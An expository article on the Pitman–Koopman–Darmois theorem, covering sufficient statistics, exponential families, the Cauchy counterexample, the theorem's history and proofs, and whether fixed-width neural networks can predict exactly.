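# The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem and whether networks of fixed width must approximate

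## Sufficient statistics, exponential families and the question about networks

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem is a result in mathematical statistics about when a few numbers can replace a large sample from a distribution with an unknown parameter, without losing information about the parameter. Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman arrived at it independently in 1935 and 1936. For some families of distributions, two or three real numbers are enough, however many independent samples are drawn. The theorem states that, under certain regularity conditions, only exponential families have this property. The normal, Poisson and gamma distributions are all exponential families.

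Ninety years later, the theorem comes up in discussions of neural networks. A network that predicts a sequence one symbol at a time uses activation vectors of a fixed length, which seems to limit the size of any summary of the past. That would mean the network can at best approximate a process that needs an ever-growing summary. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what counts as a summary and how we measure its size.

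### Sufficiency

A statistic is any function of the observed data, such as the average of a sample, its largest value or the complete list. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1922) wrote that the object of statistical methods is "the reduction of data". He meant replacing the data with a few numbers that ideally contain all the relevant information. Fisher called a statistic sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the value of the parameter. According to Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Sufficient Statistics*, Fisher had apparently noticed this property two years earlier, without naming it, in a paper on two ways of measuring the spread of observations.

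In the modern definition, a statistic T is sufficient for a parameter θ if, given the value of T, the distribution of the full data is the same for every θ. Suppose a coin with unknown probability p of heads is tossed three times and lands heads twice. The possible sequences are HHT, HTH and THH. Each has probability p²(1 − p), so given two heads each has probability 1/3, whatever the value of p. Once the number of heads is known, the order of the tosses therefore gives no further information about p. Someone who knew only the count could pick one of the three sequences at random and have a sample just as good as the original for learning about p.

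Fisher conceded that his criterion gives little direct help in finding a sufficient statistic. The factorisation theorem does help. According to it, T is sufficient exactly when the density of the data splits into two factors,

f(x; θ) = g(T(x); θ) · h(x),

where h does not involve θ, and g involves the data only through T. For discrete data the proof is short. If T is sufficient, the probability of x equals the probability of the value T(x), which may depend on θ, times the probability of x given that value, which does not. Those are g and h. Conversely, suppose the split holds. To get the probability of x given T(x) = t, divide g(t; θ)h(x) by the sum of g(t; θ)h(y) over all samples y with T(y) = t. The factor g cancels and no θ remains. Jerzy Neyman gave a version of the theorem in 1935, Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage a much more general one in 1949, and R. R. Bahadur lifted a remaining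 restriction on h in 1954, as Richard Dudley's lecture chapter *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) records.

The likelihood is the density of the observed data, viewed as a function of θ. Since h does not depend on θ, two samples with the same value of T have proportional likelihoods. A Bayesian who multiplies each likelihood by the same prior and rescales gets the same posterior distribution for both.

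Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, since the whole sample is a sufficient statistic. For independent draws from one distribution, the order doesn't matter, so the sorted sample is sufficient too. The goal is to find the smallest sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. For example, if x is a single observation from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance, both x and |x| are sufficient, but x is not minimal because |x| does not determine its sign. Dudley's notes *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003) give this example, along with Bahadur's theorem that a minimal reduction exists whenever all the distributions have densities relative to one common measure.

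Many textbooks state that T is minimal sufficient if T(x) = T(y) holds exactly when x and y have proportional likelihoods. This test is valid when the densities vary continuously with the parameter θ, as they do in both examples below, but *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) shows that it is false as usually stated. The counterexample uses normal samples with unknown mean θ and variance 1. For each θ, the joint density is reset to zero at a single point, and the points are chosen so that every possible sample has zero density for some θ. These changes alter no probabilities, so the sum of the observations is still sufficient. But no two different samples now have proportional likelihoods, so by the test the entire sample would be minimal sufficient.

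With that proviso, the minimal sufficient statistic is equivalent to the likelihood curve, up to a constant factor. John Wentworth's post *Generalizing Koopman Pitman Darmois* makes the same point in Bayesian terms: the posterior is a sufficient statistic and can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. The length of the shortest lossless summary is therefore the number of real numbers needed to identify one curve among all those that a sample of size n could produce.

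### Normal data and exponential families

Suppose the observations are 1, 2 and 6, and they come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and unknown variance σ². The product of the three densities is

(2πσ²)^(−3/2) · exp(−(Σx² − 2μΣx + 3μ²) / (2σ²)).

The data enter the likelihood only through the sum, Σx = 9, and the sum of squares, Σx² = 41. The sample 0, 4, 5 has the same sum and sum of squares, so its likelihood is the same function of μ and σ, and inference within the normal model cannot distinguish the two samples. Both give an estimated mean of 3 and a maximum-likelihood variance of 14/3. With a million observations, the two sums would still be enough, along with the count n, which statisticians usually treat as given.

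An exponential family is a set of distributions with densities of the form

h(x) exp(η(θ)·T(x) − A(θ)),

where T has finitely many components, η is a matching list of functions of the parameter, and A makes the total probability equal one. For the normal family T(x) = (x, x²) and η = (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)). When one multiplies the densities of n independent observations, the exponents add, and the data meet the parameter only in the term η(θ)·ΣT(xᵢ). By the factorisation theorem ΣT(xᵢ) is sufficient, and it has the same number of components at every sample size. Taking in a new observation means adding T(x) to a running total. For Poisson counts T(x) is x itself. For gamma data with known scale and unknown shape it is log x, so the product of the observations is sufficient.

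T can contain redundant components, such as 2x + 1 alongside x, so the order of an exponential family is defined as the smallest number of components that T can have. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, shows how to reach this number by removing components until none of those left in T is a linear combination of the others plus a constant, and doing the same for η. The number left does not depend on how the components are removed. The order is 2 for the normal family with unknown mean and variance, and 1 if the variance is known.

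The order need not equal the number of unknown parameters. Cavalcante and Patriota work through a normal distribution with mean θ and variance kθ², where k is a known constant and θ is positive. Only θ is unknown, but η has two entries, 1/(kθ) and −1/(2kθ²). No fixed linear relation holds between them as θ varies, so the sum and the sum of squares are both still necessary.

### Cauchy data

The same three numbers could instead be draws from a Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)) and an unknown location θ. Fisher described how this curve arises. If lines are drawn in random directions through a point at unit distance from a straight line, the places where they cross that line follow a Cauchy distribution centred at the foot of the perpendicular from the point.

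For 1, 2 and 6 the likelihood is a constant divided by

(1 + (1 − θ)²)(1 + (2 − θ)²)(1 + (6 − θ)²),

which multiplies out to

θ⁶ − 18θ⁵ + 124θ⁴ − 420θ³ + 781θ² − 786θ + 370.

For 0, 4 and 5 the polynomial is

θ⁶ − 18θ⁵ + 124θ⁴ − 396θ³ + 565θ² − 378θ + 442.

The two have the same coefficients of θ⁵ and θ⁴, because those depend only on the sum and the sum of squares. Their coefficients of θ³ differ because they also depend on the sum of cubes, which is 225 for one sample and 189 for the other. Given 1, 2 and 6, the likelihood of θ = 1.5 is about 9.4 times that of θ = 4.5. Given 0, 4 and 5, the ratio is reversed. A statistician who had kept only the sum and the sum of squares could not tell whether to prefer a value of θ below 3 or above it.

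The general proof uses the roots. A factor 1 + (xᵢ − θ)² vanishes at the complex numbers xᵢ + i and xᵢ − i, so a sample of size n gives a polynomial of degree 2n with roots xᵢ ± i. If two samples have proportional likelihoods, their polynomials have the same roots, and the samples contain the same numbers. The likelihood curve thus determines everything about the sample except its order. The sorted sample is minimal sufficient, as *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* and Cavalcante and Patriota both prove. A fourth observation would bring in the sum of fourth powers, a fifth the sum of fifth powers, and so on. No smooth summary with fewer than n real values keeps all the information in n Cauchy observations. (Smoothness matters here, and it is among the theorem's conditions.)

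The sample median still estimates the location well, and its error shrinks as the sample grows. It is not sufficient, though, because two samples with the same median can have quite different likelihoods. Fisher pointed out that the sample mean is useless for estimating the location, since the mean of a hundred Cauchy observations has exactly the same distribution as a single observation.

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem shows that the Cauchy case is the norm. Under its conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as n grows. According to John D. Cook's post *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020), the statistician Persi Diaconis called this result a kind of paradox. Statistics is useful because it reduces large amounts of data to a few numbers, but the theorem suggests that this is impossible unless nature follows very special laws. Diaconis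 offered two ways to resolve the paradox. A summary may grow with the data, and the theorem does not cover summaries that keep nearly all of the information.

### From estimating to predicting

The task of a device that predicts a sequence is to assign probabilities to future symbols given the past ones, not to estimate θ. Sufficiency carries over to this setting if the past replaces the data and the future replaces the parameter. A function of the past is sufficient for prediction if the distribution of the future given that function equals the distribution of the future given the entire past. Such a function may assign the same value to two pasts only when they lead to the same forecasts.

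Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, base their definition of a world model on this notion. They also include actions, because they want to simulate an AI agent's environment. They show that the complete history always works as the state of such a model, and compare this to Borges's character Funes, who cannot forget anything. The remaining problem is to find out how much of the history can be dropped.

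When the symbols are independent draws from a distribution with unknown θ, the two kinds of sufficiency connect directly. The forecast is an average over the posterior,

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ f(xₙ₊₁; θ) p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθ,

and the posterior depends on the data only through a sufficient statistic for θ. Whatever is sufficient for estimating θ is therefore sufficient for prediction.

Forecasting only the next symbol can require less information than forecasting later ones as well. If a coin's bias has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the probability of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). This is 1/2 after one head and one tail, and also after five of each. If another head comes up, the forecast rises to 3/5 in the short history and to 7/13 in the long one. A predictor that had stored only "1/2" could not make both updates. It must keep any information that changes the forecast,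 either now or after some possible continuation.

Other processes have a hidden part that changes over time. In a hidden Markov model, for instance, an unobserved Markov chain emits the visible symbols. The natural summary is then the belief state, the probability distribution over everything hidden that is relevant to the future, given the symbols so far. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Karl Åström's 1965 work with showing that, when the model is known, the belief state can replace the complete history in making decisions under partial observation. An unknown parameter counts as hidden and relevant, so the posterior over θ in the coin example is also a belief state.

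Researchers have begun to use sufficiency to evaluate trained networks. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) considers a transformer that chooses actions after seeing a list of earlier actions and rewards. If the transformer behaves like a Bayesian whose reward model is an exponential family, it must choose actions with the same probabilities after any two lists that have the same sufficient statistic. Similarly, a normal model must treat the samples 1, 2, 6 and 0, 4, 5 alike, because they have the same sum and the same sum of squares.

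### The argument about networks

Several writers have asked what the theorem implies for minds and machines. The forum post *KPD is a weak obstruction* considers whether brains, which summarise their sensory input heavily, must either discard most of the relevant data or contain representations of exponential families. It argues that the theorem assumes too much about how the data arise to be a serious obstacle. Wentworth, by contrast, expects exponential-family form, at least approximately, in most places where short summaries exist. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) uses exponential families as the reference model for the internal state of a finite agent.

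For neural networks the worry can take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. Exact prediction requires holding a sufficient statistic of the past.
2. A network of fixed width holds a fixed number of real values.
3. Outside exponential families, no sufficient statistic has a fixed dimension.
4. Processes with infinitely many belief states, or with belief states that form a fractal, lie outside exponential families.

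The conclusion is that a network of fixed width can only approximate the correct forecasts for such a process.

An exact predictor must hold a sufficient statistic, almost by definition. If its memory merges two pasts that call for different forecasts, at least one of its forecasts will be wrong. Exact prediction is also the right standard for a network, because it is the goal of training. Networks that predict sequences usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the symbol that came next. With unlimited data and capacity, the minimum lies at the Bayesian forecast, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) explains.

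Width means the number of real values in a network's activation vector at one position and layer. Designers choose it before training, and it stays the same however long the input is. But how much of the past a network "holds" depends on more than its width. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* contrasts recurrent networks, which compress the past into a state of fixed size, with transformers, which keep a representation of earlier symbols that attention can access again. The second premise is unclear about which of these kinds of network it covers.

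Some existing results for networks of fixed width are already stated as approximations. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) considers a transformer whose activation vectors have a fixed dimension and encode a posterior over a finite list of training tasks. Under further conditions on that encoding, two extra layers are enough to bring the next-symbol forecast within any chosen tolerance of the Bayesian one. The tolerance can be arbitrarily small but not zero, so such a theorem is compatible with the argument's conclusion.

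The claim about fixed dimension is the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem without its conditions. The issue arises in practice in *Neural Approximate Sufficient Statistics for Implicit Models* (2020), which trains a network to output a sufficient statistic for data from a simulator and so must fix the number of outputs in advance. The paper cites the theorem as the reason no universal choice exists, and uses twice the number that an exponential family would need.

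The fourth premise has to extend the theorem from independent samples to processes. It is appealing partly because the belief states of a general predictor can be very complicated. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats a language model's next-symbol forecast as an average over possible tasks, each of which may depend arbitrarily on the history, and notes that the posterior over such tasks is essentially infinite-dimensional. To make the problem tractable, it considers only tasks for which counts of symbols, or of transitions between them, are sufficient. In some hidden Markov models, the belief states form a fractal, with fine structure at every scale, and it is natural to suspect that no short list of numbers could keep track of a position in it.

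The number of belief states may be infinite. The belief dimension is the number of real values needed to specify one belief state, however many states there are. The number of bits needed to store a belief state depends on the desired precision. For example, a line segment contains infinitely many points, and a single real value locates any of them, but writing that value down exactly can take infinitely many bits. Fractal dimension measures how densely a set of belief states fills the space it lies in, so it can be a fraction, and it never exceeds the belief dimension. The second and third premises concern the number of real values, while the fourth starts from the number of belief states or the shape they form. To reach its conclusion, the argument must derive a number of real values from that number or shape.

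## The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem and its proof

Fisher believed a version of the third premise before anyone had proved it. Statisticians had no precise statement with a complete proof until the 1960s, and the conditions they added in the meantime determine which data the premise covers.

### From Fisher's claim to a theorem

Fisher (1934), in *Two New Properties of Mathematical Likelihood*, used the factorisation of the likelihood to derive the form the likelihood must take when a sufficient statistic exists. Führer (2019), in *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, a thesis from Vienna, retraces the derivation. Fisher found that the log-likelihood is a function of θ times a sum over the observations, plus one term in θ alone and one in the data alone. This is the one-parameter exponential family, but Fisher attached no importance to the form.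 According to Dudley, he also claimed that if n observations can be reduced to fewer than n numbers, even at just one sample size, the family must be exponential. That is true under suitable conditions, which Fisher did not supply. Dudley quotes the statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen, who found Fisher characteristically "mathematically somewhat imprecise".

Darmois presented his version to the French Academy of Sciences on 8 April 1935. The printed note, less than two pages long, gives the exponential form for one parameter and for several, but no proof. Darmois returned to the result in a 1936 book, but Führer found no derivation there either.

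Koopman (1936) gave the first rigorous proof in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*. He had submitted the paper three weeks before Darmois's talk and seems not to have known of Darmois's work. Koopman asked whether a statistician who keeps only a few statistics and discards the observations loses "relevant information". He assumed that there are as many statistics as parameters and that the densities are analytic, meaning that a power series represents them near every point. He wrote out the proof only for two parameters and three observations, and he concluded only that the density has exponential form locally, near each point.

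Pitman published last, in December 1936, and started from Fisher's measure of the information that a sample holds about a parameter. His derivation is short and informal, and later authors criticised its gaps, but it is broader than the other two. Pitman also considered distributions whose range depends on the parameter, and sets of several statistics for a single parameter. His version therefore covers the normal distribution with mean θ and variance kθ², while Darmois's does not, because it pairs each parameter with one statistic.

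Dynkin (1951), in *Necessary and sufficient statistics for a family of probability distributions*, introduced the idea that organises the modern proof, the rank of a family. The rank is roughly the number of independent functions of one observation that the family's log-likelihoods involve. Dynkin concluded that a family of infinite rank has no non-trivial sufficient statistic at any sample size. Tan (1969), in *A Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on Necessary and Sufficient Statistics*, reports that Lawrence Brown found in 1964 that a theorem underlying the concept of rank does not follow from its stated hypotheses. Tan repaired the theorem by requiring a certain exceptional set to be countable.

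Dudley credits the current form of the theorem to Brown's 1964 paper for single real observations, and to Barndorff-Nielsen and Pedersen (1968), in *Sufficient Data Reduction and Exponential Families*, for observations with several coordinates. The theorem is hard to find in the standard books. Barndorff-Nielsen's 1978 monograph cites it without stating it precisely, and Brown's 1986 monograph does not cite his 1964 paper.

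### The statement

In Dudley's version, each observation takes values in a connected open set U, such as an interval of the real line. The family is any set of at least two distributions that have continuous densities, strictly positive everywhere on U. Suppose that for some numbers k < n there is a continuous statistic T that turns n independent observations into k real values and is sufficient for the family. Then:

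- if k = 1, the family is an exponential family of order 1;
- if k > 1 and the densities also have bounded, continuous first derivatives, the family is an exponential family of order at most k.

When the observations are single real numbers, the densities in the second case may have finitely many kinks. The statement does not require the densities to vary smoothly with a parameter, or even to be indexed by one.

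Sufficiency here means that the ratio of any two likelihoods is a function of T for every sample, with no exceptions even on sets of probability zero. This is slightly stricter than the usual definition, but it is a mild requirement for continuous, positive densities. Continuity also rules out changing a density at a single point, which is the change that made the textbook test for minimal sufficiency fail.

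The number k counts real values of unlimited precision, so the theorem limits the dimension of a summary but not its size in bits. The threshold n is the number of observations, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates in the data. Suppose each observation is a point in the plane and the distributions in the family differ only in the distribution of the first coordinate. Then the n first coordinates, half of the 2n numbers in the sample, are sufficient, but the family need not be exponential.

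### One parameter and one number

If everything in sight is differentiable, calculus is enough to prove the case k = 1. Pitman's derivation takes much the same route. Let f(x; θ) be positive on an interval that does not depend on θ, and let T be a sufficient statistic with one real value, computed from at least two observations. Taking logarithms in the factorisation theorem gives

Σ log f(xᵢ; θ) = log g(T; θ) + log h(x₁, …, xₙ).

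Differentiating with respect to θ removes h. Differentiating the result with respect to one observation xᵢ then removes every term on the left except the one that contains xᵢ. Write M(x, θ) for the mixed derivative ∂²log f(x; θ)/∂x∂θ, and G(T, θ) for ∂²log g(T; θ)/∂T∂θ. The chain rule gives

M(xᵢ, θ) = G(T, θ) · ∂T/∂xᵢ.

Now pick a reference value θ₀ at which M is never zero, and divide this equation by the same equation at θ₀. The factor ∂T/∂xᵢ cancels:

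M(xᵢ, θ) / M(xᵢ, θ₀) = G(T, θ) / G(T, θ₀).

The only observation on the left side is xᵢ, and the right side is the same for every i. So the ratio computed from x₁ equals the ratio computed from x₂, for any x₁ and x₂. Varying x₁ while holding x₂ fixed therefore cannot change the ratio, so it is a function of θ alone, which we call ν(θ).

Two integrations finish the proof. We have M(x, θ) = ν(θ)M(x, θ₀), and integrating over x gives

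∂log f(x; θ)/∂θ = ν(θ)u(x) + c(θ),

where u(x) is the derivative of log f with respect to θ at θ₀, and c(θ) collects whatever does not depend on x. Integrating over θ, starting from θ₀, gives

log f(x; θ) = η(θ)u(x) − A(θ) + log f(x; θ₀),

where η is the integral of ν and A is minus the integral of c. This is an exponential family with the single component u(x), and f(x; θ₀) plays the part of h(x).

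The proof uses independence in the second differentiation. When the observations are independent, the log-likelihood is a sum of terms that each contain one observation, so differentiating in xᵢ leaves an expression in xᵢ alone. If the observations were dependent, the neighbours of xᵢ would generally remain on the left-hand side, and the ratio could vary with them.

The derivative ∂T/∂xᵢ can depend on the other observations, even though the left side of the equation before the division depends only on xᵢ and θ. T therefore need not be a sum, and the argument cannot be shortened by assuming that it is. For example, the product of the observations is sufficient for the densities θx^(θ−1) on the interval from 0 to 1, with θ positive. For two observations, T = x₁x₂, so ∂T/∂x₁ = x₂, which does not involve x₁. Here G(T, θ) = 1/T, so x₂ cancels in the product of the two factors, leaving x₂/(x₁x₂)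 = 1/x₁ = M(x₁, θ).

Setting θ = θ₀ after the first differentiation shows that the sum Σu(xᵢ) is a function of T. This function is one-to-one because its derivative is never zero; otherwise M(xᵢ, θ₀) would vanish somewhere. In the example, u(x) is log x plus a constant, and the logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms. The sum, its cube and its exponential would all serve equally well as T.

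Multiplying out the equality of the two ratios gives a quick test that involves no division:

M(x₁, θ)M(x₂, θ₀) = M(x₂, θ)M(x₁, θ₀).

For the Cauchy distribution with unknown location, M(x, θ) = 2(1 − (x − θ)²)/(1 + (x − θ)²)². Take x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1/2, θ = 1/2 and θ₀ = 0. The left side is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, and the right side is 2 × 2 = 4. The two sides differ, so two Cauchy observations have no one-number sufficient statistic of the smooth kind considered here.

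### The span of the log-likelihood ratios

For larger k, it helps to work with the distributions themselves rather than the parameter. Let Q be a fixed reference distribution in the family, and for every other distribution P in the family, let φ_P(x) = log(f_P(x)/f_Q(x)) be the log-likelihood ratio of a single observation. After n observations, a Bayesian's log odds for P against Q are the prior log odds plus Σφ_P(xᵢ). If T is sufficient, Σφ_P(xᵢ) is a function of T for every P.

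Let S be the set of continuous functions φ for which T determines the sum Σφ(xᵢ). If φ and ψ belong to S, then so do φ + ψ and any multiple of φ, so S is a vector space. It contains the functions φ_P, and it also contains the constant functions, because the sum of a constant over n observations does not depend on the data.

Suppose that every function in S is a combination of the constant 1 and k functions φ₁, …, φₖ. Then each density in the family has the form

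f_P(x) = f_Q(x) exp(a₀(P) + a₁(P)φ₁(x) + … + aₖ(P)φₖ(x)),

so the family is exponential of order at most k. To prove the theorem, it is therefore enough to show that a continuous statistic with k values leaves room in S for at most k independent functions besides the constant.

The log-likelihood ratios also explain why the order of an exponential family does not depend on how one writes the densities. Together with the constants they span a space whose dimension is the order plus one, as Dudley shows, and this space depends only on the distributions. For normal distributions compared with the standard normal, the log-likelihood ratio is

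x²/2 − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ,

which is a combination of 1, x and x². The dimension is 3 and the order 2.

The log-likelihood ratio of the Cauchy distribution centred at θ to the one centred at zero is log(1 + x²) − log(1 + (x − θ)²). If a linear combination of these functions, for several different non-zero values of θ, were constant, its derivative would be zero. But each θ contributes a fraction to the derivative with denominator 1 + (x − θ)², which becomes infinite at the complex numbers θ ± i. The other terms are finite there and cannot cancel it, so every coefficient must be zero. Each further value of θ therefore adds a dimension, and the span is infinite-dimensional. As a result, a Bayesian with Cauchy data cannot track all the log odds with any fixed list of running totals.

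### Why one continuous number allows one function

When k = 1, the densities need not be differentiable. Dudley's proof, which follows Barndorff-Nielsen and Pedersen, uses little more than the intermediate value theorem. Consider two real observations, and let φ belong to S, so that φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) = ζ(T(x₁, x₂)) for some function ζ. Suppose φ(y) = φ(z) for two points y < z, but T(x₀, y) = s and T(x₀, z) = t differ, say s < t. Then φ must be constant near x₀, for the following reason.

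After moving y and z closer together if necessary, we may assume that T(x₀, u) lies strictly between s and t for every u between y and z. Since φ has the same value at both ends of this interval, it reaches its minimum or its maximum at some point v inside. Say it is the minimum, and let t₀ = T(x₀, v). As u runs from y to z, T(x₀, u) takes every value from s to t, so t₀ is where ζ is smallest on that range. Now move x₀ slightly, to x. By continuity T(x, y) is still below t₀ and T(x, z) still above it, so T(x, w) = t₀ for some w between y and z. This gives

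ζ(t₀) = φ(x) + φ(w) ≥ φ(x) + φ(v) = ζ(T(x, v)) ≥ ζ(t₀).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities are equalities. Hence φ(x) + φ(v) = ζ(t₀) = φ(x₀) + φ(v), so φ(x) = φ(x₀).

Let φ and ψ be any two functions in S, with φ not constant. Then there are points y and z with φ(y) ≠ φ(z). For every x₀, T(x₀, y) and T(x₀, z) differ, because T determines the sums φ(x₀) + φ(y) and φ(x₀) + φ(z), which are different. Let c be the number for which ψ − cφ takes the same value at y and z. By the previous step, ψ − cφ is constant near every x₀, and because U is connected, it is constant on all of U. So ψ is a multiple of φ plus a constant, and the family is exponential of order 1.

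### Why k continuous values allow at most k functions

For k > 1 the proof uses derivatives. Suppose that S contained k + 1 differentiable functions f₁, …, fₖ₊₁ such that no combination of them is constant, apart from the one with all coefficients zero. Take k + 1 real observations and form the k + 1 sums

Σf₁(xⱼ), Σf₂(xⱼ), …, Σfₖ₊₁(xⱼ).

This map turns k + 1 numbers into k + 1 numbers. The inverse function theorem guarantees that it is one-to-one near a given sample if the determinant of the matrix of derivatives fᵢ′(xⱼ) is not zero there.

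Induction on the number of functions shows that some sample has a non-zero determinant. A single non-constant function has a non-zero derivative somewhere. For m functions, the induction hypothesis lets us choose the first m − 1 observations so that the determinant for f₁, …, fₘ₋₁ is not zero. As a function of the last observation x, the full determinant is then a₁f₁′(x) + … + aₘfₘ′(x), where the coefficients are fixed and aₘ is not zero. If this sum were zero for every x, a₁f₁ + … + aₘfₘ would be constant, contrary to the assumption.

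So near some sample, the k + 1 sums determine all k + 1 observations. Since T determines the sums, different samples in that neighbourhood must have different values of T. Then T would map a small region of (k + 1)-dimensional space continuously and one-to-one into k-dimensional space, which is topologically impossible.

The obstruction is easy to see for k = 1 with the functions x and x². The determinant for two observations is 2(x₂ − x₁), which is nonzero at the sample (1, 2), so the sum and the sum of squares determine both observations near that sample. Let D be the value of T at a point on a small circle around (1, 2) in the plane of samples, minus its value at the opposite point. Moving the point half a turn around the circle swaps the two points and changes the sign of D, so by continuity D is zero somewhere in between. Two opposite samples therefore have the same T but different sums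 or sums of squares, so no single continuous number can determine both sums. The same result holds for larger k by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which states that every continuous map from a sphere in (k + 1)-dimensional space to k-dimensional space takes equal values at some pair of opposite points.

Koopman's 1936 proof uses the same determinant. Its entries are derivatives of log-likelihood ratios at several reference values of the parameters. Koopman argued that the determinant must be zero everywhere, then integrated the resulting equation to find the density. The test that the Cauchy distribution failed is the two-by-two case of this condition, for parameter values close together.

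The case of observations with several coordinates reduces to the real case. If S contained too many independent functions on a region of the plane, those functions would already be independent on some finite set of points in the region. Since the region is connected, a smooth curve within it can pass through all of these points. Restricting the observations to the curve lets a single real number describe each one, and the functions remain independent there.

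The extra smoothness for k > 1 allows the proof to use the determinant and the inverse function theorem. Dynkin's result also assumes continuous derivatives, and Denny (1969), in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics*, found that the weaker Lipschitz condition is not enough for it. Another option is to require the statistic, rather than the densities, to be smooth. Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, considered distributions that give positive probability to exactly those sets of real numbers that have positive length. A family of such distributions must be exponential if it has a sufficient statistic that reduces two or more observations to one real number and, near each sample, changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data.

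### One sample size is enough

The proof for k values used exactly k + 1 observations, but the theorem allows any n > k. If n is larger than k + 1, we fix the extra observations at arbitrary values in U. Their likelihood factors then do not depend on the remaining k + 1 observations, so T, with the extra entries held fixed, is a continuous sufficient statistic for those k + 1. The exponential form therefore follows even if T exists for only one sample size n > k.

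The converse is immediate, because the exponents of independent observations add. It requires neither continuity nor smoothness, and it holds for discrete data too. Only the other direction, which the argument about networks uses, needs the theorem's conditions.

Under the theorem's conditions, the minimal number of continuous values that can replace a sample without loss depends on whether the family is exponential. In an exponential family, this number rises with the sample size until it reaches the order of the family and then stops. The normal family with unknown mean and variance, for example, needs one value for one observation and two for every larger sample. If the family is not exponential, the minimal number equals the sample size n, so it cannot grow slowly, for example like the logarithm of n. A million real observations then cannot be replaced by 999,999 continuous values without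 loss. Therefore, if three continuous values can replace four observations without loss, the family is exponential and three values can also replace a million.

The observations need not all have the same distribution. Führer describes a 1963 paper in which Edward Barankin and Ashok Maitra extended the theorem to independent observations with different densities, each of exponential form.

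## Why the theorem needs smoothness and a fixed support

Dudley's version of the theorem assumes continuous densities that are positive on one connected set, a continuous statistic, and a factorisation that holds for every sample. If any of these assumptions fails, a statistic made of fewer numbers than the theorem allows can be sufficient. Some such statistics are in everyday use, but others would become unusable once a computer rounded them.

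### A support that moves with the parameter

Suppose the observations come from the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to θ, with θ unknown. The density is 1/θ on the interval and zero beyond it, so the likelihood of n observations is θ^(−n) if θ is at least as large as the largest observation, and zero otherwise. The maximum is therefore sufficient at every sample size, and updating it takes one comparison. For example, any three observations with maximum 6, such as 1, 2 and 6, give a likelihood of zero below θ = 6 and θ^(−3) from there on.

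This family is not exponential, because an exponential is never zero and so all members of an exponential family have the same support. The proof fails at its first step, which takes logarithms of likelihood ratios. An observation of 5 is possible under θ = 6 and impossible under θ = 4, so its log-likelihood ratio is infinite. Inside the support the density does not vary with x, and the data carry information about θ only through the endpoint of the support. A stricter smoothness condition on the statistic would not exclude this example, since the maximum never changes by more than the largest change in any observation.

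A support that depends on the parameter does not always allow a short sufficient statistic. If a Cauchy distribution with unknown location θ is truncated above at an unknown point, the likelihood still contains a polynomial in θ whose roots determine every observation.

### Packing two numbers into one

If a summary need not be continuous, the number of real values in it does not limit how much data it can hold. Dudley illustrates this by alternating decimal digits. For example, 0.27 and 0.64 combine to give 0.2674. The digits in odd places give back 0.27, and those in even places give back 0.64. The same method works for longer decimals and for a thousand numbers. Some numbers have two decimal expansions, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, but always choosing the one ending in zeros keeps the code one-to-one.

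For every n, there is a one-to-one map from lists of n real numbers onto the real line that is measurable in both directions, meaning regular enough for probability theory. If the theorem allowed all measurable statistics, one number would therefore be sufficient for every family, including the Cauchy, at every sample size.

Interleaving is discontinuous in both encoding and decoding. With y = 0.64, raising x from 0.29999 to 0.3 moves z from about 0.2695 to 0.3604. Lowering z from 0.2700 to 0.2699 changes the decoded x from 0.20 to 0.29. Requiring continuity only on most samples would not rule interleaving out, because by Lusin's theorem every measurable function is continuous when restricted to a suitable set of nearly full measure.

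### A continuous function that is one-to-one almost everywhere

Requiring the statistic to be continuous is still not enough under the usual definition of sufficiency, which ignores sets of probability zero. *A continuous real-valued function on E^n almost everywhere 1-1* (Denny, 1964) constructs a continuous function that maps n real numbers to one and is one-to-one outside a set of measure zero. *Existence of Continuous Functions That Are One-to-One Almost Everywhere* (Izzo, 2016) extends the result to general metric spaces, under a mild condition on the measure.

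We cut a thin cross out of the square, leaving four smaller squares with gaps between them. We then cut a thinner cross out of each of these, and continue forever. If the crosses shrink fast enough, the remaining points fill, say, 99% of the area. Now we assign the four squares to four separate intervals on the line, the four squares inside each to four separate subintervals, and so on, so that each remaining point gets its own number. Because gaps separate the pieces, nearby remaining points get nearby numbers, so the map is continuous.

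The function extends continuously across the crosses, where at first it gives many points the same value. The next step is to select a similar dust of points inside the crosses and adjust the function slightly so that it is one-to-one there too. Step n changes the function by at most 1/2ⁿ, so the functions converge to a continuous limit. That limit is one-to-one on all the selected points together, which cover all but a set of zero area.

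Let T be such a function, applied to two Cauchy observations. With probability one, T determines the sample, so it is sufficient in the usual sense. T is also continuous and real-valued, and the Cauchy densities are smooth and positive everywhere. But T fails the theorem's requirement that the factorisation hold at every sample. The half-turn argument in the theorem's proof shows that, on a small circle around the sample (1, 2), T takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. These two samples contain different numbers, so their Cauchy likelihoods are not proportional, and the factorisation cannot hold at both.

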